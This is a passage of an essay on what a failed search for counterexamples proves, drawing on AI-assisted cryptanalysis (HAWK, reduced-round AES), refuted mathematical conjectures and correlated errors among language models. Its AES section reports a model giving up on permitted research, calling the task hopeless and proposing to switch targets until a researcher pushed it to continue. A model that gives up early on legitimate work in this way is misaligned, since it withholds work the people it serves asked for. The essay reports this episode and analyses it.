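To raise that figure, we need a reason to think that very rare exceptions are unlikely, such as a convincing explanation of why consent always prevents a wrong. An adaptive search can test that explanation where it looks weakest, but it doesn't measure how often the principle fails in ordinary life, because the searcher picks cases that challenge the principle.

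## What "no known attacks" means in cryptography

Cryptographers also have to decide how far to trust claims that nobody has refuted. Bank payments, private messages and software updates all rely on cryptographic schemes, almost none of which have been proved safe from efficient attacks. The one-time pad is an exception, but it needs a secret key as long as the message. For many other schemes, the best available proof shows only that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. People believe the problem is hard largely because nobody has found a quick solution, and AI systems refuted some beliefs of this kind in 2026.

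When cryptographers say that a scheme has "no known attacks", they are reporting the result of a search. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) gives the usual inference that the more attacks a scheme survives, the more confidence researchers have in it. This inference is close to Popper's idea of corroboration, and cryptographers have built institutions around it.

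### Open competitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known of these competitions. Cryptographers from around the world submit schemes, and everyone then tries to break them in several rounds over several years (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026, *CryptanalysisBench*). NIST drops candidates after each round and makes one or more of the survivors a federal standard. The first competition, in the late 1990s, had 15 entries, five of which reached the final round. The winner became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind.

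NIST has since held competitions for post-quantum schemes, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. One is for digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message. Fourteen candidates entered the second round, and nine advanced to the third in May 2026 after another 18 months of evaluation, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

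The organisers want attackers to break any candidate that can be broken. In *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged people on NIST's behalf to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs. A cryptographer who breaks a candidate gets a publication and a reputation, and may also eliminate a rival's design. Some attackers also win money. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of a scheme called SIKE.

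SIKE shows the danger of trusting a scheme because it has no known attacks. It was a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, based on an idea from 2011. It had reached the fourth round of NIST's main post-quantum competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022, with an attack that took about an hour on one computer. They relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, which nobody who attacked SIKE had connected with it for a decade.

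SIKE seems to be unusual, though. Fluri and colleagues collected 47 NIST candidates with known practical attacks, and only SIKE had got past the second round. The early rounds therefore catch most of the known practical weaknesses, but we can't infer from this figure how many weaknesses remain unknown.

### HAWK and its near misses

HAWK was one of the nine signature schemes in the third round. Its designers started from a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and disguised it with a secret transformation. An attacker would have to undo that transformation to forge signatures.

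Cryptographers measure a scheme's security by the number of steps in the best known attack. If that attack takes 2^64 steps, the scheme has 64 bits of security, and each lost bit halves the attacker's work. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had reduced the number of steps needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The research took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave it advice on managing the project.

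According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers, and nobody had proposed using it. The versions meant for use would still take far too much computation to break. But the attack weakened them too, and restoring their security would have meant doubling the key size. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, so its designers withdrew it from the competition. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reports that they did so about 17 hours after the attack became public, although Anthropic had told them about it in June.

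HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, but its record was weaker than that suggests. In 2024 other researchers found a symmetry in the lattice that defeated the assumption behind HAWK's security. The designers reworded the assumption to allow for that symmetry, much as a philosopher might add an exception to a moral principle. Then van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, proved that an attacker who knew another suitable symmetry could at least halve the number of bits. They knew of no such symmetry and wrote that their work "provides confidence" in the reworded assumption. A year later, Mythos Preview found a symmetry that completed the attack.

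Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, told Leiden University that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. An attack that fails by one step should worry us more than one that gets nowhere, because somebody may supply the missing step, but a simple count of the attacks HAWK survived would treat both as points in its favour. NIST was more careful, and when it sent HAWK into the third round, it said that a main challenge would be to understand HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions", a remark quoted in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026).

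We can apply the same test to moral principles. Suppose judges reject twenty counterexamples to the consent principle. If they reject all of them immediately and unanimously, the principle has held up well. If they reject several by three votes to two, or only after a long argument about what "competent" means, a slightly better counterexample may well succeed. A report that gives only the number of rejections leaves out this difference.

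One of the AI agents working on HAWK dismissed the decisive idea as infeasible before another agent made it work. A searcher who records that an approach "doesn't work" may only have given up too early.

### A cipher too well studied to attack

Anthropic's second result concerned AES, a cipher that scrambles a message by repeating an operation called a round. The AES-128 version has ten rounds. Nobody can break all ten in practice, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many they can break. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, since it requires the victim to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't work on the full cipher.

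At first the model declined to try, ending its early runs with messages that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible "so they don't try". The model then rewrote its own working instructions to look for new ideas and soon found some for six rounds of the cipher. When the researcher asked for seven, it went back to looking for simple attacks, and the next morning it proposed switching to another cipher. Each time, the researcher told it to continue. The model had the main idea for the faster attack about three days later.

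The model wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find, although it was right that nothing was easy to find. It presumably learned this pessimism from the many people who have written that AES is strong. People can make the same mistake. A graduate student has good reason to avoid a cipher that experts have failed to break for 25 years, because she needs results before her funding ends. If most students reason this way, the cipher's reputation discourages the attempts that would test it, and its twenty-fifth year without a break adds much less evidence of its strength than its fifth did.

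This is only one episode, and encouragement was not the only change, since the model also worked much longer and with better instructions. But it suggests that anyone reporting an unsuccessful search should record whether the searcher really tried. Lack of effort is probably a bigger problem in ethics. Hardly any philosopher looks for a counterexample to "torturing someone for fun is always wrong", and a language model asked for one might reply after a moment that there are none. The principle may well be true, and we have other reasons to believe it, but the lack of counterexamples adds little to them.

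### Measuring the attackers

Cryptographers can estimate how good an attacker is by testing it on schemes they already know are weak. Fluri and colleagues built such a test from 191 schemes. An AI agent receives a scheme's code and writes a program to attack it. A checker holds the secrets, such as a key, and reruns the program with newly chosen ones. If the program still succeeds, for example by recovering the new key, the scheme counts as broken.

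People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The weakest of the five models, GLM-5.2, broke 32 of these, a detection rate of 65%, and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42, or 86%. The false-alarm rate is close to zero, because a program that doesn't work fails the check. If these rates held for other schemes, surviving an attack by GLM-5.2 would multiply the odds that a scheme has no practical weakness by about 3 (49/17), and surviving one by Mythos 5 would multiply them by 7 (49/7).

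Both figures are probably too high. People had already found the 49 weaknesses, so these are likely to be easier to find than those that remain. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of some of the attacks, although Fluri and colleagues checked the models' work and found that it often used a different approach from the published one.

Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack on the other 142 schemes. The models broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. They also found flaws that nobody seems to have reported before, including an error in one scheme's published security proof. Many of these schemes had left their competitions early, and few people had reason to study them afterwards. "No known practical attack" was true both of AES, which thousands of people have examined, and of schemes that almost everyone had forgotten.

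### Counting a failed search as evidence

In November 2026 a group of experts had to judge how much evidence an unsuccessful search for attacks provided. Anthropic had used AI to study two kinds of lattice. Structured lattices have algebraic patterns that make cryptographic schemes faster, and NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on them. Unstructured lattices lack these patterns, so schemes based on them are slower but may give an attacker less to exploit.

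Anthropic found a new quantum algorithm for some problems about structured lattices. The amount of computation it needs starts at an enormous level but grows much more slowly than that of earlier methods as the structured parts of the lattice get larger. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) points out that the standards use lattices far too small for the algorithm to help. Even so, Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

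The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a newly formed panel of 21 experts, assessed the findings on November 30. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the scale of the new attack as "galactic". Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The group expected others to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether any improvement would threaten schemes in use.

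Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind them. The group called this "meaningful evidence" that mainstream schemes based on unstructured lattices are secure.

That conclusion seems reasonable, partly because the same project had succeeded against structured lattices. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence when we know the searcher can find something new and difficult. But the successful attack exploited patterns that unstructured lattices lack, so it is little evidence that the searcher can find other kinds of weakness. The theoretical results therefore matter, because their support for the schemes doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched.

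The group urged AI laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Otherwise, an outsider can't distinguish a scheme that resisted a month of work from one that a model abandoned almost immediately, as Mythos Preview nearly did with AES.

### Attacks that nobody publishes

Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed something more serious. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they reported that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected, and the companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected schemes and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

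The statement adds that the weaknesses "have always existed". They correspond to genuine counterexamples that everyone who searched earlier had either missed or kept quiet about.

"No known attacks" is weaker evidence of security because someone who finds an attack may keep it secret. Birch (2026) raised this possibility in October in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, after noticing that a large batch of mathematical papers from OpenAI contained nothing on cryptography. He asked why anyone who could break an important scheme would say so. In 1917 the British decoded a German telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico and leaked it in a way that hid their ability to read the code, so that Germany would keep using it.

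"No known attacks" means that no one has published an attack. Attackers may have found one and kept it secret, and how likely that is depends on what they gain by keeping quiet. Suppose a group of attackers would find 90% of weaknesses and would never report a false one. If they publish everything they find, their silence multiplies the odds that a scheme is sound by 10. If they publish only half, they report 45% of weaknesses, and their silence multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

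Outsiders can sometimes learn more from what insiders do. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) reports that American and British authorities aim to complete the move to post-quantum encryption by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Companies seldom do this kind of work early without a reason, though these two may have been responding partly to a government call to hurry.

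This secrecy conflicts with the review group's request, because a full account of what the companies tried might help criminals repeat it. Ethics rarely has this problem, since publishing a counterexample to the consent principle endangers almost nobody. People who search for moral counterexamples could therefore publish every case they tried, with the verdicts and the time they spent, and have less excuse than the laboratories for not doing so.

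### How far ethics resembles cryptography

The greatest difference between cryptographic attacks and moral counterexamples is in how they are checked. The attack on HAWK-256 produces a key, and anyone can test whether the key works, so the result doesn't depend on judges who might share a prejudice. This kind of test is possible only for attacks that somebody can run. The attack on seven-round AES would take too much computation to run, so people had to check the reasoning. The model developed it in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. People also have to check the reasoning behind a moral counterexample, but this is harder because they may not agree even on what would make it correct.

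A philosopher can make her name with a good counterexample, as Gettier did with his short paper on knowledge, much as a cryptographer can with a good attack. But a cryptographer gets credit for an attack that works, while a philosopher gets credit for a case that other philosophers accept, even if they are mistaken. Philosophers are also penalized for some discoveries. One who thought she had found a case of permissible slavery might well keep it to herself, and then the survival of "slavery is always wrong" would partly reflect what people are willing to publish.

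Cryptographers also prepare for their schemes to be broken. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) describes the extra signature schemes as "cryptographic insurance" in case someone breaks the lattice problems behind the current standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Someone unsure about the consent principle could similarly do only what satisfies both that principle and another that forbids making people much worse off. The second principle would probably rule out the slavery contract even if the first allowed it.

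A second cipher only adds some computing time, however, while a second moral principle can forbid something good. This one might forbid a healthy woman from giving a kidney to a stranger. And although a cautious person can use the combination to decide how to act, she can't use it to learn which principle is true.

Having alternatives also limits how far people will go to repair a scheme. HAWK's designers could have saved it with larger keys, but it would then have lost to its competitors, so they gave it up. Drucker and Mahowald's models were under no similar pressure to abandon their definitions, and kept lengthening them. Philosophers could set a similar limit by agreeing in advance how many exceptions a principle may acquire before they prefer a rival.

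### A "reduced-round" moral principle

Cryptographers learn how much safety margin a cipher has left by attacking weakened versions of it, which they can't learn just from the fact that the full cipher has survived. To do the same in ethics, we need versions of a principle that are easier to refute. One way to get them is to remove a qualification. Without the word "informed", the consent principle implies that a surgeon does no wrong if he hides a serious risk from a patient who agrees to the operation. Without "freely", it implies that a robber does no wrong if his victim hands over the money at gunpoint. These cases immediately refute the altered versions but not the original principle, which doesn't apply to either case.

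The logic is the same as with ciphers. Removing a qualification makes the principle cover more cases, so any counterexample to the full principle is also a counterexample to the reduced one, but not necessarily the other way round. A principle with no qualifications to remove can be broadened instead. For example, "lying is always wrong" can be broadened to "trying to mislead people is always wrong". A conjuror who misdirects an audience without saying anything false is a counterexample only to the broader principle.

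Reduced principles test the searcher, since anyone who can't refute the consent principle without "informed" is unlikely to find a subtle flaw in the full version. They also let her approach the full principle in steps. She could start with the gun, then replace it with a threat of dismissal, and then with the mere absence of any other job, which is how Wackenheim described his own situation. If the judges still say somebody is wronged when the pressure is so slight that the principle's defenders count the consent as free, she has refuted the full principle. If the judges change their minds long before that point, the principle has some margin.

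Recording the effort at each step would help. Suppose searchers need 5 cases to refute the version without "freely" and 50 to refute the version without "informed", and then find no counterexample to the full wording in 500. The last result means more than it would alone, because the same searchers were able to refute the versions with a word missing.

Cryptographers' experience is a reason not to read too much into such a margin. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best known attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES took about 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps, so breaking one version gives little indication of how many steps the next will take. A method that breaks a weakened scheme may also fail completely on the full one. When Fluri and colleagues had a model design weaker versions of less familiar schemes, it sometimes introduced new flaws by accident, and the attacking models exploited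 those instead. A carelessly reduced principle could likewise fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the original.

Moral principles also have a problem that ciphers don't. AES-128 has ten rounds no matter what attacks are found, but nobody has settled how much pressure makes consent unfree. A defender can therefore reinterpret "freely" as easily as "competent" to avoid a counterexample, and the margin will seem as wide as before.

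## Mathematical conjectures that survived long searches

Mathematicians rarely have to argue about whether a counterexample is genuine. If someone claims that a particular number breaks a rule, anyone can check the arithmetic, and a program such as Lean can check a long proof line by line. The false-alarm rate is therefore close to zero, so the only remaining question is how good the search was.

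### Confirmed cases can all come from one end

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 has three (2 × 2 × 3), and 1 counts as even because it has none. When n is 10, the split is exactly five to five. The conjecture holds for every n up to 906,150,256. It fails at the next number and at most of the 338,000 or so that follow, then holds again for a while. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it must fail somewhere, but nobody found a specific failure until two years later.

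Franz Mertens's conjecture of 1897 had an even better record. It uses a scoring rule in which a number gets 0 points if some prime divides it twice. Otherwise it gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Mertens conjectured that, for any n above 1, the total score of the numbers from 1 to n never gets as far from zero as √n. For n = 10, the total is −1 and √n is about 3.2. The conjecture holds for every n up to 10^16, and between n = 200 and that point the total never gets even 60% as far from zero as √n. Yet in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that the total eventually goes past √n, though they did not find where. Later work showed only that the first failure comes before e^(1.59 × 10^40), a number with about 7 × 10^39 digits.

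Mertens's total, divided by √n, behaves like a sum of infinitely many waves, and it gets large only where many crests coincide. Each wave repeats at regular intervals in the logarithm of n. On that scale, checking every number up to 10^16 covers a distance of about 37, while the first failure could be as far away as 1.59 × 10^40. The 10^16 confirmed cases were therefore a tiny sample from one end of the range, much as thousands of hospital cases would be a narrow test of the consent principle.

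Odlyzko and te Riele got their result by calculating 2,000 of the waves very precisely and using a new algorithm to look for a place where the biggest ones line up, rather than by checking more numbers. Their search was adaptive, aimed at where the conjecture was weakest. Specialists had also had reason for doubt since 1942, when A. E. Ingham showed that Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures both required exact whole-number relations among the waves' frequencies, which nobody had any reason to expect.

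### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if we place n points on a flat surface. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Erdős did somewhat better by choosing the grid's spacing carefully, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The number of pairs would stay below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.001, once n was large enough.

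An internal OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture in 2026. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof and discuss why people had missed it. Noga Alon thinks it is fair to say that everyone in the field had thought about the problem.

We can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Similar number systems give other arrangements of points. The natural way to extend Erdős's idea is to choose one of these systems and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin explains that this gives Erdős's bound again whichever system we choose, so a mathematician who tried it would have seen no sign that the choice mattered. The OpenAI model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used an infinite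 sequence of increasingly complicated number systems. The theorems it needed to build the sequence were already in the literature.

Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using increasingly complicated systems, but he found the idea "very scary" because such calculations are long and often lead nowhere.

Nobody would have found the counterexample by drawing points. In the mathematicians' version of the proof, the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, so the guaranteed number of pairs one unit apart reaches twice the number of points only when the number of points has about 5 × 10^36 digits. Sawin has since raised the exponent to about 1.014 (Senger 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*).

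The conjecture had survived for 80 years, but few people seem to have spent much of that time trying to refute it. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof, but he always said he believed the conjecture, and Thomas Bloom thinks that most people therefore tried to prove it. Timothy Gowers, who had worked on it a little, writes that he never thought of trying to disprove it. Most of the model's recorded reasoning, by contrast, went into building a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the model's proof could have found a counterexample themselves in about the same time, but that without the proof they would have had no particular reason to try.

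A different system has since reached the same main idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a 15-round run using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. The researchers chose the problem knowing that a counterexample existed, so the run is not evidence of how often such searches succeed. It does suggest that more than one searcher could find the counterexample.

### Two hypotheses about algorithms

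The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis is that no method can lower the exponent 2. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis similarly puts the exponent at 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. A method with a lower exponent would be a counterexample. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods that lower the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Claude discovered the key algorithm and checked the main results in Lean, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm.

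Computer scientists already knew that a fast way of finding triangles in certain networks would give fast methods for both 3SUM and APSP. Since both of those problems seemed hard, they took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard too. But it also meant that anyone who solved the triangle problem quickly would refute both the hypothesis that 3SUM is hard and the hypothesis that APSP is hard.

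The new algorithm uses techniques that were already more than 40 years old. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a method for multiplying certain large tables of numbers, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published the year before. Coppersmith's method seemed unsuitable for the triangle problem because it computes every entry in the answer, and the problem needs only a few. The new algorithm follows his method but skips the steps that affect only unwanted entries.

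Skipping steps in this way would save too little with most multiplication methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried something similar with other identities and failed. Schönhage's identity works, but only for lopsided networks in which one of three groups of points is much smaller than the others. Earlier research had concentrated on other proportions. So at least two able researchers had roughly the right idea but had not combined it with the right identity and the right kind of network.

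There had also been hints that these hypotheses were less secure than some others. Researchers had long known fast ways to solve 3SUM and APSP in more generous models of computation, such as those that count only certain comparisons between the numbers. They know of no such shortcuts for another problem, CNF-SAT, and the hypothesis about its difficulty has not been refuted. As with the near misses against HAWK, people could learn something from these partial successes that they could not learn from the number of years without a refutation.

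### Five refutations and two proofs

In December 2026, OpenAI's model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. One such space is enough to refute the conjecture, and Lean has accepted a proof that one exists (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). Morrison, who helped develop the ideas behind one of the model's two disproofs, joked in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that this disproof might be nonsense because nobody had yet checked it in Lean.

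Anthropic's model settled the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself. The model built an operator that doesn't, and the model's formal proof passed three separate checkers in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026).

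Other conjectures turned out to be true. The Riemann hypothesis (1859) implies that certain solutions of an equation connected with prime numbers all lie on one line. People had checked more than 12 trillion of these solutions, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), and one solution off the line would have refuted the hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s that certain quantities can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications.

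Long survival does not guarantee that a conjecture is true. The Riemann hypothesis and Mertens's conjecture were both confirmed in enormous numbers of cases, but Mertens's conjecture turned out to be false. Still, five refutations and two proofs do not show that most surviving conjectures are false.

One reason is that the five refutations are not independent. A single algorithm refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses and several related ones, so listing the related ones too would have made the record look even worse without any further discovery. The list also mixes conjectures that nearly everyone believed, such as Erdős's, with questions that had long divided experts, such as the invariant subspace problem.

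False conjectures may also be easier to settle than true ones. Gowers at first thought the OpenAI model had proved the unit distance conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. Suppose 80 of 100 famous conjectures are true and 20 are false, and AI systems settle half of the false ones but only a tenth of the true ones. They would publish ten refutations and eight proofs, so more than half of the settled conjectures would be false, although only a fifth of the original hundred were.

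### Problems that nobody solved

AI companies also choose which problems to try and which results to announce. Alon and colleagues include a warning from Wood that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. Failed attempts do sometimes become public. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, but one that had also produced progress on a related problem. Senger worked on the upper limit for unit distances between 2015 and 2021, got stuck, and released the work only after the AI result had made the problem popular.

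The number of problems attempted would help to correct for this. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the manuscripts in October 2026, it said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. If we count each of the manuscripts' 372 groups of related results as one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it was given. This percentage is a much better guide to the model's abilities than the number of manuscripts alone, but it isn't the rate at which surviving conjectures turn out to be false. To calculate that rate, we would need to know which of the problems were conjectures, how widely people believed each one beforehand, and which way each was settled.

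It also tells us little about the conjectures that the model left open. The search was short in most of the successful cases. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most took an average of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. If such a search would refute 10% of false conjectures, surviving it multiplies the odds that a conjecture is true by only about 1.1. If the model would also have proved 10% of the true ones, its failure to settle a conjecture is no evidence about whether the conjecture is true, because true and false conjectures are equally likely to stay open.

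Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems in April 2026, about a month before the OpenAI result on one of them, the unit distance conjecture. The list is useful because he chose the problems without knowing which ones AI systems would solve, although ten are too few for a reliable rate and he picked them partly because they were hard. People who test moral principles could similarly publish a list of principles before the search begins, then report what happened to every one.

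### Where moral principles differ

A mathematical conjecture no longer depends on its survival record once someone proves it. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, the 12 trillion solutions checked so far would no longer matter much as evidence for it. Nobody has a comparable way to prove the consent principle, so its supporters have to keep relying on arguments for it and on its record against counterexamples.

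Mathematical terms are also much harder to stretch than "competent" or "freely". Nobody could have rescued Erdős's conjecture by arguing about what "distance" means. But mathematicians sometimes repair a refuted claim by making it vaguer. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention that researchers could restrict the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses to "combinatorial" algorithms, which would exclude the new algebraic algorithm. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of "combinatorial", so a defender of the restricted hypotheses could dispute whether a future algorithm counts.

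An exception that refutes a mathematical claim may hardly matter in practice. Even if we ignore the new 3SUM algorithm's enormous fixed overhead, its lower exponent would halve the number of steps only for lists of about 10^376 numbers. Pólya's rule has no exceptions below 906 million. A moral principle with equally remote exceptions would be false as a standard but could still be an excellent guide. Even rare exceptions can matter in ethics, however, because a principle that gave the wrong answer about only one person in a million would be wrong about some 8,000 people alive today.

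## Whether many searchers count as more than one

The unit distance conjecture survived the attention of a whole field, partly because most people seem to have tried to prove it rather than refute it. People who search for counterexamples to a moral principle can also share an approach that misses them. Ten failed searches may support the principle little more than one does if all ten searchers would have missed the same counterexamples.

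### A blind spot that everyone shares

Suppose a principle is false, and each of ten searchers has a 50% chance of missing its counterexamples. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss is about 1 in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). If they also never reject a true principle, surviving all ten searches multiplies the odds that the principle is true by about 1,000.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the counterexamples lie in a blind spot that all ten share, perhaps because none of them ever thinks about irrevocable consent. Otherwise each searcher misses 37.5% of the time, independently of the rest. A searcher working alone still misses half the time, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. But the chance that all n searchers miss is

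0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375ⁿ

This never falls below 20%, so survival can never multiply the odds by more than 5.

| Searchers | Factor if misses are independent | Factor with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5.0 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 5.0 |

If ten independent searchers found no counterexample, our confidence in the principle would rise from 20% to 99.6%, but it would rise only to 56% if the ten had the shared blind spot.

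Testing the searchers one at a time would not reveal the blind spot, and even testing them in pairs might not. In the example, two searchers both miss 31% of the time. That figure would be the same if there were no blind spot and half of all false principles had easy counterexamples, which each searcher misses 25% of the time, while the other half had hard ones, which each misses 75% of the time. But all ten searchers would then miss only about 3% of the time, and 30 would hardly ever all miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen 2026) gives the general result that data on pairs do not determine how often three or more searchers all fail together.

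### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. The gain in reliability they calculated depended on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

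Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Using students from two universities did not help, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all turned up at both. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in theory but not always on a computer that rounds its numbers, and nothing about that mistake is specific to Virginia or California. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

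About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that this may be partly because debugging and testing remove the mistakes that only one person makes and leave the ones that many people make. For the same reason, any remaining counterexamples to an old moral principle are probably ones that most searchers miss.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. The 48 programs that passed the initial tests came from several companies' models and used three programming languages, but they still failed together on 429 tests, against 115 expected. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The extra programs still helped, since a single program failed 387 of the million tests on average and a majority vote of three programs failed 131.

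### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

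More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 for five small open models. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

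n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula gives 1.4 for the three leading models. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise this above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. But the formula describes how precisely the average vote measures something, while the success of a search depends on the chance that every searcher misses a given counterexample.

Chen measured something much closer to that chance, so this is the strongest current study for our purpose. Chen gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the errors of every pair of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of problems. Chen also gave a group of models 79 science questions, with and without a list of possible answers. With the list, there was no question that all the models got wrong, but without it they all failed on ten questions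 (12.7%). Searching for a counterexample is more like answering without the list, because nobody supplies a set of cases that includes the right one.

The best single model missed 23% of the science questions without the list. If a search for counterexamples had the same miss rates, survival would multiply the odds by about 4 with the best model alone and by about 8 with the whole group. Adding the other models would therefore not quite double the strength of the evidence. Both figures are rough, since there were only ten shared failures and answering science questions differs from finding counterexamples to a moral principle.

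Not every study finds that better models have more similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 between the errors of eight weaker models across 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between those of the two best, Claude and Gemini. Kim and colleagues tested far more models on far more questions, so their result probably deserves more weight. But the exception is a good reason to measure the correlation for the models in a search instead of assuming it.

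Shared errors matter less in a search than in a vote, because only one model needs to find a genuine counterexample, provided that the judges recognise it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%.

### Agreement that comes from competence

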